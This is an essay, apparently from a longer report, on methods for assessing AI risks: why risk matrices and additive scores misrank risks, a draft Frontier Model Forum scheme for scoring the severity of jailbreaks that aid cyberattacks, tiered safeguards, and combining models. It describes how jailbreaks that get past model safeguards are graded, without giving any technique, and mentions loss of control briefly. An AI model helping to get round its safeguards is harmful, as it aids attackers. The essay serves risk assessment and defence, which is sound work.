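Let probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and call anything above 0.5 "high". A risk with 0.51 on both scales is high on both and gets the top rating. A risk with a probability of 0.49 and a severity of 1.0 is high on only one and gets a middle rating. Their expected harms are

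$$0.51 \times 0.51 \approx 0.26 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.49 \times 1.0 = 0.49$$

The risk with the lower rating has nearly twice the expected harm. Relabelling the cells can't fix this, because expected harm ranges from 0.25 to 1 in the top cell and from 0 to 0.5 in the cell next to it. Whichever cell ranks higher, some pairs of risks will be in the wrong order.

More bands make each cell smaller, but the cells still overlap in expected deaths. On the scale of Wisakanto and colleagues, a 90 percent chance of 19 deaths is rated 4, and a 1.1 percent chance of 21 deaths is rated 5. The first risk amounts to about 17 expected deaths and the second to about 0.23, so the lower-rated risk is more than seventy times as large. A rating of 4 covers risks from 0.01 to 350 expected deaths.

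Cox also found that a grid can do worse than chance when severe harms are rarer than mild ones, which is the usual pattern. Suppose the probability and severity of every risk add up to 0.75. A risk with a probability and severity of 0.375 is low on both scales and gets the bottom rating, though its expected harm is 0.14. A risk with a probability of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 gets a middle rating, though its expected harm is 0.035. Under this assumption, every risk with the bottom rating has a higher expected harm than every risk with a middle rating, so a planner would do better to reverse the order.

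Adding scores has the same weakness. If "low" scores 1 and "high" scores 2, the risks in Cox's first example score 4 and 3, again in the wrong order. Addition makes sense only if each extra point multiplies harm by the same factor on every scale, such as ten. Even then, rounding each quantity to a whole point can reverse the order of two risks with similar totals.

Bands are still a sensible way to record an estimate that is accurate only to within a factor of ten. But an assessor who already has numbers should multiply them before rounding. In the blackout example, the expected number of deaths is 0.6 with the original safeguards and 0.2 with the better ones, and that difference is lost when both are scored as 4.

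### Adding scores for safeguard failures

The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a scheme that depends on adding scores. It rates jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past an AI model's safeguards, and so far covers only those that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, raters score four components from 0 to 3:

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
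|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools | Similar to a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

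The first two components measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Raters add the results to get an overall rating from low to critical. Capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest. Without a ceiling, a jailbreak that anyone could find and use would get a high rating even if it gave attackers no new capabilities.

The ceiling removes the most obvious errors, but raters still have to assume that a point on one scale is worth a point on another. When a technique that required special infrastructure becomes public, the number of potential attackers might rise a thousandfold, while a wider scope might only double what each attacker can do. The Forum defines the scores in words, so nobody can tell whether the points represent equal increases in harm.

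The baseline for capability gain also rises as AI models improve. A jailbreak that scores 0 in 2028 may be far more dangerous than one that scores 0 in 2026, because it is compared with the better tools attackers will have by then. A moving baseline is reasonable for deciding which safeguard failure to fix first, since fixing one that adds nothing to existing tools would hardly reduce the harm. But the scores don't show how the risk to society changes over time. The Forum is collecting comments on the draft until December 21 and advises against relying on it before then.

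Extending the scheme to biology would not make the two domains comparable, because its components don't include the number of victims or the size of the loss. A jailbreak for cyberattacks and one for biological weapons could both be rated "critical" with the same four scores, even though one might lead to stolen money and the other to an epidemic.

### Different methods for different domains

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with safeguards set in advance for each tier. The memo, which draws on a meeting of specialists at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests estimating probability and severity in numbers where possible, using scenarios where that is impossible, and relying on capabilities alone only where scenarios fail too.

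They think cyberattacks are the risk best suited to measurement in numbers. Security specialists have long managed these attacks, which gives a baseline for measuring AI's effect. Attackers should also be able to exploit weak systems before well-defended ones, so small losses should give warning of larger ones, and existing reporting systems should reveal many of the attacks. But some victims don't report attacks, and the usual databases don't record whether AI played a part. The warning could also be short if a new model is much more capable than the last.

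Caputo and colleagues think the severity of loss of control is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much, but they hope researchers will develop a way to do it. They write that damage to fundamental rights and to the information environment seems "inherently qualitative". They don't specify which method to use for biological attacks.

In a scenario-based system, the top tier is a harmful scenario that has fully come true, and lower tiers are partial versions of it. In an invented example for the information environment, the top tier might be an election whose result most voters can't verify, and a lower tier might be a fake result that misleads one city for a day. The lower tiers let a regulator respond before the worst happens if the harm arrives in stages, but a sudden loss of control might give no such warning.

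Choosing between numbers and qualitative description for a whole domain is probably too coarse. Cybercrime includes both mass fraud, with millions of attempts, and espionage by leading states, which leaves few public records. Anyone with the records can count how many women a hiring program rejects, even if there is no agreed measure of the wrong done to each of them. Assessors could instead choose a method for each step of a scenario, using counts where they exist and judgment elsewhere.

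The memo puts capability tests last, while Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to base their decisions mainly on them. Jonas Schuett co-wrote both papers. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the memo is read as a standard to work towards and the earlier paper as advice for the meantime. Caputo and colleagues agree that capability tests are simpler and avoid some of the uncertainty of risk estimates.

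A safety margin that grows with the likely error can account for unequal evidence across domains. Suppose a regulator accepts at most a 1 percent chance of some harm. If estimates in one domain could be too low by a factor of two, the regulator might act at an estimate of 0.5 percent. If they could be too low by a factor of ten, it might act at 0.1 percent. This gives a company a reason to improve its measurements, because a smaller error lets it release more capable models.

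Even with tiers, someone still has to decide which harms are equally bad. If a 5 percent chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack and a partly realized election scenario each put a system in the "dangerous" tier, the regulator has treated them as equivalent without measuring the election harm. Caputo and colleagues think that setting tiers for such harms requires public deliberation as well as better science. They run into the unit problem again when they consider the benefits of AI, because they are unsure how to compare economic growth with lives lost in a terrorist attack. For now, they would concentrate on the harms.

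### Models built in different ways

If each domain has its own method, comparing domains means comparing results from differently built models. The 22 specialists at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe did not agree on how to do this, even for two models of the same attack. One team might use a fault tree and another a Bayesian network, and nobody has established which structure suits which AI risk. Teams could make their results more comparable by building models from shared parts. In cybersecurity they can start from MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of hacking tactics that Murray and colleagues used, but biological weapons and loss of control have no equivalent.

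The participants largely agreed that the field needs several models. If models with different assumptions give similar results, people can be more confident in those results. If the results differ, analysts can look for the assumption responsible. But agreement is weaker evidence when the models share experts, data or authors.

Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Jackson and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI, but the catastrophes being modeled haven't happened, so no model has a record of predicting them. Analysts could give the models equal weight, but then a team could change the average by submitting several versions of its own model.

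Many of the estimates are also lower bounds, because they cover only the scenarios that analysts chose to model. Suppose analysts estimate cyber losses at $3 billion from nine scenarios, and biological losses at $4 billion from a forecast that covers every route to an epidemic. If the nine scenarios account for only half of the cyber losses, the real cyber figure is $6 billion, and it is wrong to rank biological losses higher. Jackson and colleagues call for methods to judge how much of a domain a set of scenarios covers, because nobody yet has an objective test of when a set is large enough.

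Within one domain, agreement on rankings may matter more for decisions than agreement on amounts. Suppose that, according to one model, better filters would prevent $20 million in cyber losses and faster software repairs $10 million, while another model gives $2 billion and $1 billion. The filters rank first under both models, so a developer choosing between the two measures can ignore the hundredfold disagreement. But suppose a government is also considering a biosecurity measure that costs the same and would prevent $200 million in harm. That measure is better than both cyber measures under the first model and worse than both under the second, so the government has to find out which model is closer to the truth.
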